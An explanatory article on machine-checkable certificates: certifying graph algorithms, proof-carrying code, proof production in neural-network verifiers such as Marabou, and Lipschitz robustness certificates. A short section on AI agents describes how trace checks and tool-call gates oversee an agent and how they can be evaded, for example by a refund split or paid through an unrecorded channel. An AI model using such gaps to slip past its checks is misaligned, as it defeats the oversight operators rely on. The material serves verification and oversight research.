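# Machine-checkable certificates for learned predictors and AI agent behaviour

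## Certificates, checkers and what each has to be trusted for

In computer science, a certificate is evidence that a program supplies with its answer so that others can confirm the answer without trusting the program. The party that produces the evidence is the prover, and the program that accepts or rejects it is the checker. Researchers developed the idea for graph algorithms, for operating systems that load other people's code, and for the automated solvers used in hardware and software verification. They now apply it to machine learning, where the untrusted program is a learned predictor (a function fitted to data) or an AI agent, which uses such a predictor to choose actions and carries them out through other software. Nobody wrote down the rules that a learned predictor follows, so people can learn little about how it will behave by reading its code.

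The standard first example comes from graph theory. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and the problem is to decide whether the points can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A conventional program answers only yes or no, which gives the user no help in checking the answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that returns a colouring if one exists and otherwise returns an odd cycle, which is a closed path with an odd number of lines. An odd cycle rules out a two-colouring because the colours would have to alternate along the path, and after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both. To verify a no answer, the checker only has to confirm that the lines are in the graph, that they form a closed path and that their number is odd.

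Finding the cycle takes little extra work. The program colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red, and so on, recording where each point got its colour from. If a line has the same colour at both ends, the program traces the records back from each end to the start, and the two paths plus that line form an odd loop. The program can always find this evidence because every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. The user doesn't need that theorem, only its easy converse, that a graph with an odd cycle has no two-colouring.

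McConnell and colleagues trace their interest in certificates to a bug in LEDA, a widely used library of graph algorithms. In 1991 LEDA gained a test for whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossings. The test used an algorithm that was well known to be correct. In 1993 a researcher sent in a graph that the program had said could not be drawn this way, along with a crossing-free drawing of it. The library's developers took some days to find the mistake. The later version returns evidence for either answer. The program is about 900 lines long, and the code that checks its evidence is 130 lines.

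### When the answer is "there is none"

Both answers to a two-colouring question have short evidence, but for many questions only one answer does. One example is whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula over true-or-false variables true. If one does, the assignment is the evidence, and the checker plugs it in. If none does, the solver prints "unsatisfiable" and there is nothing to check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that the strongest results of security analyses tend to take this second form, such as "no attack path exists" or "no input violates the policy".

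A refutation fills the gap. Philipp's small example has four clauses, all of which must hold:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Two steps show that the clauses cannot all be true. If x is false, clause 1 forces y to be true and clause 2 fails, so x must be true. But then clause 3 forces y to be true and clause 4 fails. In the proof format that Philipp uses, each such step lists the clauses it relies on, in order. The checker therefore does not have to search, which keeps it small.

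Anyone could have tried all four assignments of two variables, but 300 variables have more assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a practical refutation must be shorter than a list of them. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" does. Whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is an NP question. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, though most complexity theorists expect that they do. If they differ, no quickly checkable proof format gives every unsatisfiable formula a short refutation.

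That statement concerns the worst case, and McConnell and colleagues do not restrict certificates to problems where short evidence always exists, because certificates have worked well for some optimisation problems outside that range. The statement does mean that a counterexample and a proof that none exists require different amounts of evidence. One bad input is enough to show that a program can fail, but showing that it cannot fail requires an argument that covers every input.

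### Proof-carrying code

Arbitrary programs are even harder to check than formulas. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A computer that receives a program from an unknown source may therefore be unable to establish that the program is safe, so it makes sense to ask the producer for evidence.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, did this for packet filters. A packet filter is a small routine that an application hands to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to pick out the network packets meant for that application. It runs inside the kernel, where a stray write could damage anything. The safety policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. Certain processor registers were off limits, and all jumps had to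 go forward, which guarantees that the filter terminates.

The kernel turns this policy into a formula about the particular filter. Working backwards from the last instruction, a routine collects one condition for every memory access: a load from address a contributes "a is readable", a store to a contributes "a is writable". Call the accumulated condition at the first instruction VC₀. The safety predicate is then

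for all register values and memory contents: Pre ⇒ VC₀

where Pre describes how the kernel will call the filter, for instance that a certain register holds the packet's address and that the packet is at least 64 bytes long. The producer proves this predicate and ships the proof with the machine code. On receipt, the kernel recomputes the predicate from the code that actually arrived and checks the proof against it. An altered filter will usually yield a different predicate, which the old proof does not fit. Someone could alter the code and the proof together so that the check still succeeds, but then the altered code is safe too.

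Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C. The kernel validated each filter once, when loading it, and then ran it with no checks. Validation took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds for four filters of 8 to 47 instructions. Interpreted filters, the usual method at the time, were about ten times slower. For the one filter whose cumulative time Necula and Lee plotted, the time saved made up for the validation time after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on their network.

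The producer did the hard part. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they describe as a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it did not get stuck. When it did, the programmer had to supply facts about arithmetic. Programs with loops needed an extra statement for each loop, which Necula and Lee wrote by hand. They also warn that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, although theirs did not. They considered using digital signatures instead, which are easier to produce, but an unsafe program can also be signed, because a signature only establishes who vouches for the code.

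The packet-filter idea has returned in Linux, whose built-in analyser checks kernel extensions but rejects some safe ones because its analysis is too coarse. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes u bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − u bytes after them. The analyser tracks the second write's starting point and length separately. Each can be anywhere from 0 to 800, so it concludes that the write might reach byte 1,600. A 33-step, 852-byte proof shows that the two always sum to 800. In the research systems that *Keel* builds on, the kernel uses such a proof only where its own analysis has failed.

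### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

C(s, w) denotes the checker's verdict on a claim s with certificate w. The checker is *sound* if C(s, w) = accept implies that s is true, whatever w is, even if an attacker made it up. It is *complete* if every true claim of the given kind has some certificate that the checker accepts. Only soundness protects the user from accepting false claims, but it isn't enough to make a checker useful, because a checker that rejects everything is also sound.

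A rejection carries no information about whether the claim is true. The claim may be false, the certificate may be defective, or the checker may lack a rule that a correct certificate relies on. Philipp does not attempt completeness, because rejecting a correct certificate reduces coverage but never affects soundness. Cai and colleagues deliberately designed their checker, Keel, to reject any certificate, even a correct one, that exceeds a time and memory budget proportional to the size of the checker's input, so that nobody can stall the kernel with a huge proof. None of their 1,891 test certificates hit the limit. They also found 13 bugs in the older checker that Keel replaces, including some that let forged certificates through. That checker also rejected 16 valid certificates because it could not evaluate every operator.

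The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct or honest for an accepted certificate to imply its claim. The advantage of certificates is that the prover is outside this base. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) similarly notes that, for compilers that emit proofs, verifying the checker alone gives guarantees as strong as verifying the compiler. Checkers can also be small. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) mentions one for proof-carrying machine code, designed to be small, that has under 2,700 lines.

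But the checker is seldom the whole trusted base. In the packet-filter system, the routine that computes the safety predicate, the model of the processor and the rules of arithmetic all have to be right, and the kernel has to call the filter as Pre describes. Keel comes with a machine-checked soundness proof, but its stated trusted base still includes the analyser that produces the condition to be refuted, the formal account of the C fragment it uses, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. These dependencies matter in practice. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output matches its input, but *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) records that it has had bugs, some of which could produce wrong code without warning.

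Every such list includes the specification, the precise statement that the certificate is supposed to establish. *QED at Large* relays the point that a program can check whether a proof follows the rules of its formal system, but people have to judge whether the formal statement means what they take it to mean. If a checker for a sorting program tests only whether the output is in order, it will accept an output with half the items missing. When the LEDA developers wrote checkers, they found that some of their own specifications had hidden assumptions; one routine assumed that every point in the graph had at least one line.

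### Four kinds of claim

A *neural network* is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a *ReLU unit* that function is max(0, z), which changes negative sums to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights to fit data, and afterwards they usually stay fixed. A *language model* is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next piece. Drawing pieces one after another produces new text.

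An *agent* is a language model running in a loop with other software. The model can write a *tool call*, a request for another program to search the web, edit a file or send a payment, and the result becomes part of the text the model reads next. A *trace* is the ordered record of a run's inputs, outputs, tool calls, results and any human approvals.

Suppose a shop's AI agent handles refunds and uses a small neural network to score each request for fraud. Someone might offer the shop a certificate for any of the following claims.

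| Claim | In symbols | What the checker must hold |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring network never rates a request in a certain range as harmless | for all x in X, φ(x, f(x)) | the network's weights, the set X and the rule φ |
| This score came from running that network on this request | y = f(x), for the f behind commitment c | the commitment c, the request x and the score y |
| In yesterday's run, every refund above €100 followed a manager's approval | trace t satisfies rule R | the trace t and the rule R |
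| In every future run, refunds above €100 will follow an approval | every run possible in model M satisfies R | the rule R, a model M of the environment, and a description of the agent or of whatever restrains it |

The claim about all requests in a range is that none of them produces a forbidden output. A network of ReLU units is linear once we fix the pattern of which units output zero. Within one pattern, a short list of multipliers, called a Farkas certificate, can show that no forbidden output occurs, but a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. The checker also needs the network's weights, which a company may not want to share.

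A checker does not need the weights to verify that a computation took place. A *commitment* is a short cryptographic value that binds its maker to some data, here the weights, without revealing it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes similar certificates for agents' actions, as a cryptographic analogue of proof-carrying code. The checker neither repeats the whole computation nor sees all the private data. If a certificate proves only that the network ran, however, the output may still be wrong, since a faithfully executed network can score a fraudulent request as legitimate. McConnell and colleagues do not count the record of a program's own computation as a certificate for its answer, because the record supports the answer only if the program was correct in the first place.

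The two certificates can together show that a particular score satisfies φ. One shows that the network satisfies φ on all of X, and the other shows that the score came from the same network on a request in X. A further check is needed to confirm that the weights in the proof of φ are the committed weights.

Checking yesterday's run against the approval rule is often the easiest of the four jobs, since a trace is finite and the checker can read all of it. But the trace may be incomplete. If the agent paid a refund through a channel that nobody recorded, the trace can satisfy the rule even though the run broke it, much as a list can be sorted but have items missing. Fixing the trace with a cryptographic hash, which makes it a *frozen trace*, exposes later edits but cannot restore events that were never recorded.

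Clean traces, however many there are, don't prove that the next run will be clean. At best they support a statistical certificate, which bounds how often runs go wrong, and only if future runs resemble the sampled ones. A proof about all future runs needs a model M of what the payment system, the customers and the other tools can do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) avoids reasoning about the language model itself by putting a gate in front of its tools and requiring a proof before each call. This removes the agent from the trusted base, but the gate, the proof checker and the tools' descriptions of the world remain in it. If the payment system can split a €150 refund into two of €75 and M omits this, the shop can pay €150 without an approval even though the proof is valid.

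## Proofs that a neural network has no forbidden output in a region of inputs

The shop with the fraud-scoring network wanted to know that no request in a certain range ever scores as harmless. The range holds far too many requests to run one by one. A *verifier* is a tool that looks for a counterexample instead and tries to show that none exists. Its input, the *verification query*, consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set B of forbidden outputs, and the question is whether

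there is an x in X with f(x) in B.

If some input x in X gives an output in B, the query is satisfiable, and x is the evidence, because anyone can run the network on it. If there is no such input, the query is unsatisfiable and the network has the desired property on all of X. Usually X is a box, meaning that every input number has its own lower and upper limit, and B is a set of linear inequalities on the outputs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) points out that the problem is NP-complete, which means as hard as any problem in NP, even when X and B are this simple and the network has only ReLU units.

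The following network is small enough to verify by hand. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The forbidden outputs are those with y ≥ 1.5. A person soon notices that y is the absolute value of x and can't exceed 1, but a verifier has only the weights and the limits to work from.

### Bounds and branches

A ReLU unit has two phases: *active*, when its input is at least 0 and it outputs that input, and *inactive*, when its input is negative and it outputs 0. Once every phase is fixed, the query is a list of linear constraints, and standard algorithms quickly decide whether they have a common solution. Verifiers use bounds to avoid checking every phase pattern this way.

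Interval bounds are the simplest kind. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but doesn't exclude 1.5, because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x and can't both be 1.

Linear bounds do keep that record. If the input s of a ReLU unit can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph:

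max(0, s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

In the example, this gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which settles the query.

The verifier α,β-CROWN does this for large networks on graphics processors. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain, it takes the desired property in the form "F(x) > 0 for every x in the box". Here F would be 1.5 − y. The program puts linear bounds around every nonlinear operation and combines them across the network into a single linear function below F:

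F(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the box

We find the smallest value of the right-hand side by taking the lower limit of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each input with a negative coefficient. If the result is positive, the property holds on the whole box. In the example, the right-hand side is the constant 0.5, so the property holds.

In a network with many units, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, so the computed minimum may be negative even when the property holds. The program then splits the box into smaller parts and computes new bounds for each, since the lines fit more closely on a smaller box. It drops the parts it has settled and splits the rest again. This procedure is called *branch and bound*. According to Li and colleagues, the program can process tens of thousands of parts at once.

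In one example, the call to α,β-CROWN returns the status "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A "verified" status has the same weakness as a logic solver's "unsatisfiable". It may depend on bounds for thousands of boxes, and a programming mistake or rounding error in any of them could make it wrong. Someone who receives only the status can run the query again with another verifier. Agreement gives some reassurance, but the second verifier is also a large program that has to be correct. To produce a certificate, a verifier has to record what justified closing each part of the search.

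### Farkas's lemma and a proof with two leaves

Suppose that a verifier has only interval bounds. It can't settle the example in one go, so it splits on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x. A forbidden output in this case would have to satisfy three constraints:

y − x ≤ 0
x ≤ 1
−y ≤ −1.5

Adding them makes x and y cancel. What remains is 0 ≤ −0.5, or 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false, so no forbidden output exists with x ≥ 0. If x ≤ 0, then y = −x and the constraints are

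y + x ≤ 0
−x ≤ 1
−y ≤ −1.5

with the same false sum.

It is no accident that a contradiction of this kind turned up. Write a list of linear constraints as Av ≤ b, where v holds the variables, each row of A holds the coefficients of one constraint and b holds the right-hand sides. *Farkas's lemma* states that the list has no solution exactly when there is a vector λ of multipliers with

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

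In words, we can multiply each constraint by a non-negative number and add the results so that every variable cancels and a negative number remains on the right. Both cases above have λ = (1, 1, 1), though in general the multipliers differ. The vector λ is a *Farkas certificate*. It proves that no v satisfies all the constraints, because any such v would give 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible. As with the odd cycle in a graph, the user needs only this easy half of the theorem.

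The complete proof for the example is a tree with two leaves:

```
             -1 ≤ x ≤ 1  and  y ≥ 1.5
                /                \
            x ≥ 0               x ≤ 0
         λ = (1, 1, 1)       λ = (1, 1, 1)
         sum: 0.5 ≤ 0        sum: 0.5 ≤ 0
```

The checker tests the multipliers at each leaf. It must also confirm that the leaves together cover every case, because a tree without its right-hand leaf would leave the negative inputs unchecked.

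The linear bounds from the previous section would give a shorter proof. The constraints h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2 and 1.5 ≤ h₁ + h₂ also add up to 0.5 ≤ 0, without a split. But the first two constraints aren't part of the query, so the checker would need a rule for deriving them from the limits on x, and that rule would become part of the trusted base. Designers of proof formats for verifiers repeatedly face this choice, because an extra rule can save a great many leaves but must also be implemented correctly in the checker.

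### What Marabou records

Marabou is a neural-network verifier that combines case splits with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Isac and colleagues extended it to produce a proof tree whenever it finds a query unsatisfiable. In 2022, they knew of no other neural-network verifier that produced proofs.

Marabou keeps equations and limits apart. The equations have the form AV = 0, where V lists all the variables of the network, and each variable vᵢ has a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The certificate for a leaf is a vector w with one number per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds them all, which gives a single equation c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … = 0. It then sets every variable to whichever limit makes the left-hand side as large as possible and tests whether

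(sum of cᵢuᵢ over the positive cᵢ) + (sum of cᵢlᵢ over the negative cᵢ) < 0.

If so, the left-hand side can never reach 0 and the leaf is closed. This is another form of Farkas's lemma. The entries of w may be negative, since an equation stays true when multiplied by any number. The variables don't have to cancel, because their limits bound whatever terms remain.

In the branch x ≥ 0 of the example, with s₂ for the input of the second unit, the equations are

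x + s₂ = 0
h₁ + h₂ − y = 0
x − h₁ = 0

where the last one comes from the split, which made the first unit active. The vector w = (0, 1, 1) yields x + h₂ − y = 0. With x ≤ 1, h₂ ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1.5, the left-hand side is at most 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5.

The limit h₂ ≤ 0 isn't in the query, so the proof has to justify it in two steps. First, x ≥ 0 and x + s₂ = 0 imply that s₂ ≤ 0. This step is linear, so a vector that picks out the first equation justifies it. Second, a ReLU unit whose input is never positive outputs 0, so h₂ ≤ 0. No combination of the equations yields this step, because it depends on the bend in the ReLU function. Marabou stores such a step as a *lemma*, which consists of the new limit, the vector that justifies the earlier limit, and the name of the rule that derives the new limit from the earlier one. The developers of the prover and the checker have to agree on the list of permitted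 rules beforehand.

A run can tighten many thousands of limits, most of which never contribute to a contradiction, so storing a separate proof for each would waste memory. For the linear steps, Isac and colleagues keep two vectors per variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its current upper limit. When Marabou uses an equation to improve a limit, it combines the vectors of the limits it used, in the same proportions, and adds the vector for the equation. The new vector therefore shows how to derive the improved limit directly from the limits in the query, the splits and the lemmas, however many steps came between. The memory for these vectors grows with the number of variables times the number of equations and does not depend on how often the limits change.

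The checker walks through the tree and does the following:

1. At the root, it compares the constraints in the proof with the query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of a ReLU unit that occurs in the query.
3. On entering a branch, it updates its list of equations and limits to match that phase.
4. At each lemma, it confirms that the step follows one of the permitted rules.
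5. At each leaf, it computes the combined equation and tests whether its largest value is negative.

None of this involves a search, and the arithmetic needs no division, which makes it less prone to numerical trouble.

Each leaf is quick to check, but there can be very many of them. The tree has the same shape as the verifier's search, which in the worst case splits on all n units and produces 2ⁿ leaves. Cleverer bookkeeping probably can't keep every proof small, since a method that always produced proofs of polynomial size would show that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

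Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for airborne collision avoidance. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ phase patterns. Checking four properties per network required 180 queries, and Marabou found 113 of them unsatisfiable. The proofs for these 113 had just over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query, because bounds and lemmas had ruled out nearly all the patterns. Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them took an average of 66.5% less time than solving the queries.

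The checker accepted 97 of the 113 proofs in full and rejected a total of 77 leaves in the others. Isac and colleagues gave those leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver, which showed that each was unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right even where its evidence was defective. Rounding, which a later section covers, probably caused the defects.

These results are somewhat less favourable than they look. The team hadn't yet added proof support for all of Marabou's methods of tightening bounds and switched off the unsupported ones for the experiments, so the 5.7% doesn't include the speed lost without them. Marabou also preprocessed each query before it started recording a proof, so the proofs don't cover that step and the checker could miss a mistake in it.

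### Removing what a proof doesn't use

Memory was the practical obstacle. In later tests on the same 180 ACAS Xu queries, the proof-producing Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57. One reason is that it stores every lemma as soon as it derives it, before it is clear whether a leaf will use it.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes *dependency analysis*, which works backwards from the leaves to find lemmas a proof does not need. When a leaf closes, the contradiction relies on the upper limit of each variable with a positive coefficient in the leaf's combined equation and the lower limit of each variable with a negative one. If a lemma supplied one of those limits, the program marks that lemma as used and examines the lemma's own vector in the same way. Once the search has finished with a branch, the program can delete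 any unmarked lemma in it.

A further step discards lemmas that the contradiction doesn't need. The leaf in the example has a largest value of −0.5, and any negative value is enough for a contradiction. Suppose the query started with the limit h₂ ≤ 1 and the lemma tightened it to h₂ ≤ 0. Without the lemma, the largest value rises by 1 to +0.5 and the contradiction is lost, so this leaf needs its lemma. If the forbidden outputs were instead those with y ≥ 2.5, the largest value would be −1.5 with the lemma and −0.5 without it, so the lemma could be discarded. The program adds up these contributions, starting with the smallest, and discards lemmas for as long as the contradiction holds. This removes as many lemmas as possible for a single vector, but it needn't be the best choice for the whole tree, because some lemmas depend on a long chain of others. A global variant therefore tries to discard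 the lemmas with the longest chains first.

Isac and colleagues ran these methods on six benchmark sets. The table gives the results of the global variant. Proof size is the average number of vectors before reduction, counting leaves and lemmas together. The last three columns give changes relative to the unreduced version.

| Benchmark | Network | Proof size before | Proof size | Checking time | Solving time |
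|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 6 layers of 50 ReLU units | 302,021 | −82% | −88% | +8% |
| cersyve, control systems | 65 to 198 ReLU units | 163,592 | −69% | −80% | +20% |
| CORA, image classification | 7 layers of 250 ReLU units | 49,202 | −77% | −78% | +10% |
| MaxLeaky, types of wine | 112 units of three kinds | 55,343 | −37% | −29% | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 2 layers of 16 ReLU units | 25,550 | −69% | −66% | +7% |
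| SafeNLP, sentence classification | 1 layer of 128 ReLU units | 55,067 | −82% | −84% | +8% |

This made proofs 37 to 82% smaller and roughly 30 to 88% faster to check, but solving took 7 to 20% longer on five of the six sets. Most of the gain came from dependency analysis, which alone shortened the ACAS Xu proofs by 80% and ended the memory failures on that set. Marabou showed 107 ACAS Xu queries to be unsatisfiable within the limits, up from 82, although 29 queries now ran into the five-hour time limit instead.

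On the CORA queries in this comparison, checking an unreduced proof took 1,633 seconds on average, while the verifier took 1,278 seconds to find the answer. So a small, simple checker can be slower than the verifier whose work it checks. The global variant cut the checking time to 365 seconds.

The largest of these networks has 1,750 ReLU units, a tiny fraction of the number in a language model. The selection of benchmarks also favoured the method. Isac and colleagues used every benchmark set in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, that the proof-producing Marabou scales reasonably well on, and left out the rest.

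### Three designs without benchmark results

Another way to get a smaller proof is to prove something about a smaller network. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) start from a method that removes units with similar ranges and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with an interval. In their example, three units have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and the next layer multiplies them by 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the smaller network adds that interval in their place. Its output is then a range that contains the original network's output.

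A certificate has two parts. The first is an ordinary proof tree showing that the smaller network has no forbidden output. The second shows that the smaller network's range contains the original network's output. To verify the second part, the checker goes through the layers, confirms that the remaining weights are those of the original network and recomputes the intervals. If the smaller network has a forbidden output that the original doesn't, the merging was too coarse, and the program restores some of the units and tries again.

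That would happen with y = h₁ + h₂. Merging the two units replaces them with the interval from 0 to 2, which is the bound that failed at the start. Restoring one of them doesn't help, because y could still reach 2 in the smaller network. The method can save work only where the units it merges contribute little to the property. Elboher and colleagues expect it to produce smaller proofs, but they describe their paper as work in progress, with implementation and evaluation as the next steps.

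*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) lets the verifier calculate with rounded numbers but requires it to supply its multipliers as exact fractions, which the checker then checks in exact arithmetic. The same format can certify a bound as well as a contradiction. To show that cᵀv ≤ τ follows from Av ≤ b, the verifier supplies multipliers λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = cᵀ and λᵀb ≤ τ. For x ≥ 0 in the example, adding y − x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1 certifies y ≤ 1, which other parts of a proof could then reuse.

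Gokavarapu also proves that a contradictory list of constraints in d variables always has a Farkas certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, however long the list is. The leaf with the variables x and y uses three constraints, which is this maximum. In a real network, d also counts the internal variables, and the theorem does not limit the number of leaves. Because the certificate is exact, all the variables must cancel completely, so multipliers that are only rounded to nearby fractions will usually fail. Marabou's form of the certificate tolerates small remainders because the limits on the variables absorb them. Gokavarapu supports the format with theorems and hand-worked examples of one or two ReLU units, but presents no benchmark runs for it.

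A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), aims to reduce the number of leaves the verifier must solve by recording which splits each contradiction used. If a leaf lies below ten splits and its certificate relies on only three of them, any other branch with the same three choices is also impossible, provided the certificate's other constraints hold there. The verifier can close that branch without solving it again. Solvers for logical formulas have long used this kind of learning, and both Marabou papers name it as a goal. Gokavarapu proves that the rules are sound and outlines a way to test them on the VNN-COMP benchmarks.

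### Which verifiers produce proofs

All measurements of proof production in this section come from Marabou. In 2025 Elboher and colleagues wrote that most existing verifiers provide no formal proofs with their output, and Isac and colleagues counted only a few attempts to change that. One of those attempts checks once that a verifier's rules for bounding a network are sound, instead of recording a proof for each run. This guards against a wrong rule, but someone who receives a particular answer still has no certificate to check.

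The verifiers that scale best rely heavily on linear bounds around nonlinear functions, and proof support is hardest to add for these bounds. A proof-producing version would have to justify every bound, as in the one-leaf proof above, where the checker needed a rule for h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. Isac and colleagues list that extension as future work. Elboher and colleagues' procedure would avoid part of the difficulty by running any fast verifier on the smaller network first, then running a proof-producing one only if the fast one finds no forbidden output. The proof-producing verifier still has to repeat the work on that network, so the size of network it can handle remains the limit.

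## Robustness certificates for a single prediction

Proofs by case splitting can cover any box of inputs, but so far only for small networks. Two other kinds of certificate work for much larger networks, but they cover only the inputs close to a given one, and they leave many true claims uncertified to save computation. Both apply to *classifiers*, networks that compute a score for each of several classes and predict the class with the highest score.

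Researchers developed these certificates because tiny changes to an input can mislead a classifier. In *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) recall a network that recognised a panda in a photograph but reported a gibbon after carefully chosen noise was added.

A classifier F has *certified robustness* at an input x with radius ε if there is a proof that

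F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the straight-line (ℓ₂) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In an image whose brightness values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps each.

The certificate is still useful if an attacker has already altered the input. If x is the altered version and the original lies within ε of it, F gives both the same class. A system can therefore try to certify each prediction at run time and pass the uncertified ones to a person.

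The definition doesn't require F(x) to be correct, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere. Researchers usually report *certified accuracy* instead, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate for the chosen radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that even this number can mislead. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the "cat" classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius, because all its correct answers stay certified however large the radius is.

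### Margins and Lipschitz bounds

Suppose class j has the highest score at x, and let m(x) be its lead over some other class i. A *Lipschitz bound* for this margin is a number L that limits how fast the margin can change:

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Within distance ε of x, the margin can therefore fall by at most Lε, so class i cannot catch up if

m(x) > Lε.

If this test succeeds for every other class, the prediction is the same throughout the ball. With a margin of 3 and L = 10, the test succeeds for every radius below 0.3. A value of L near 10 is realistic, since *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports bounds of 9.8 and 10.3 for two networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits.

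We compute L from the network's weights. Multiplying two inputs by a layer's weight matrix M stretches the distance between them by at most a fixed factor, the *operator norm* of M, and a ReLU unit never increases a distance. To get a valid L, we multiply the operator norms of all layers except the last, then multiply the result by the length of the difference between rows j and i of the last matrix. We do this once per network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that each certificate then takes a single run of the network.

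The product of the layer norms is often much too large a bound. In the network from the previous section, which computes the absolute value of x, the first layer has weights 1 and −1 and the second has weights 1 and 1. Each layer has norm √2, so L = 2, although the absolute value of x never changes faster than x. If that output were a margin, the certified radius would be half what it could be. In a deep network, these overestimates multiply from layer to layer.

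Mangal and colleagues conclude that certification is useful mainly for networks trained with it in mind. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build such a network from orthogonal matrices, which leave every distance unchanged, so each layer contributes a factor of exactly 1. An ordinary training step would destroy this property, so they multiply each matrix by a small rotation at every step and remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also could not use attention, which language models use to combine information from different positions, because it has no simple Lipschitz bound. Their network instead shifts part of its data sideways by one position.

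### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

The margin test takes a few lines of code, but the Lipschitz bound L is easy to compute incorrectly. One earlier certifier estimated operator norms with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early gives an L that is too small, and the test may then accept predictions that aren't robust. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe a replacement written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that programs meet their specifications.

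Their program uses *Gram iteration*, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM n times, squaring the operator norm each time. Then it computes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never less than the operator norm, and takes n further square roots to undo the squaring, which also shrinks the excess. For a matrix with 128 columns, 11 rounds give a result at most 0.12% too high, apart from a small allowance for rounding.

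Dafny's proof covers both stages of the program. The first stage computes valid Lipschitz bounds for the margins of the given network. If the second stage accepts a list of scores and a radius ε, any input that produces those scores keeps its predicted class under any perturbation within ε.

The trusted base still includes Dafny, its compiler and three standard facts that the team entered as axioms: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two statements about matrix norms. It also includes the specification, which describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas actual networks round their results. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without the constant terms that most networks add in each layer.

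Tobler and colleagues ran it on a laptop, using three networks trained to have small Lipschitz bounds. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Images | Hidden units | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Predictions certified | Certified accuracy | Time to compute L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
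| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

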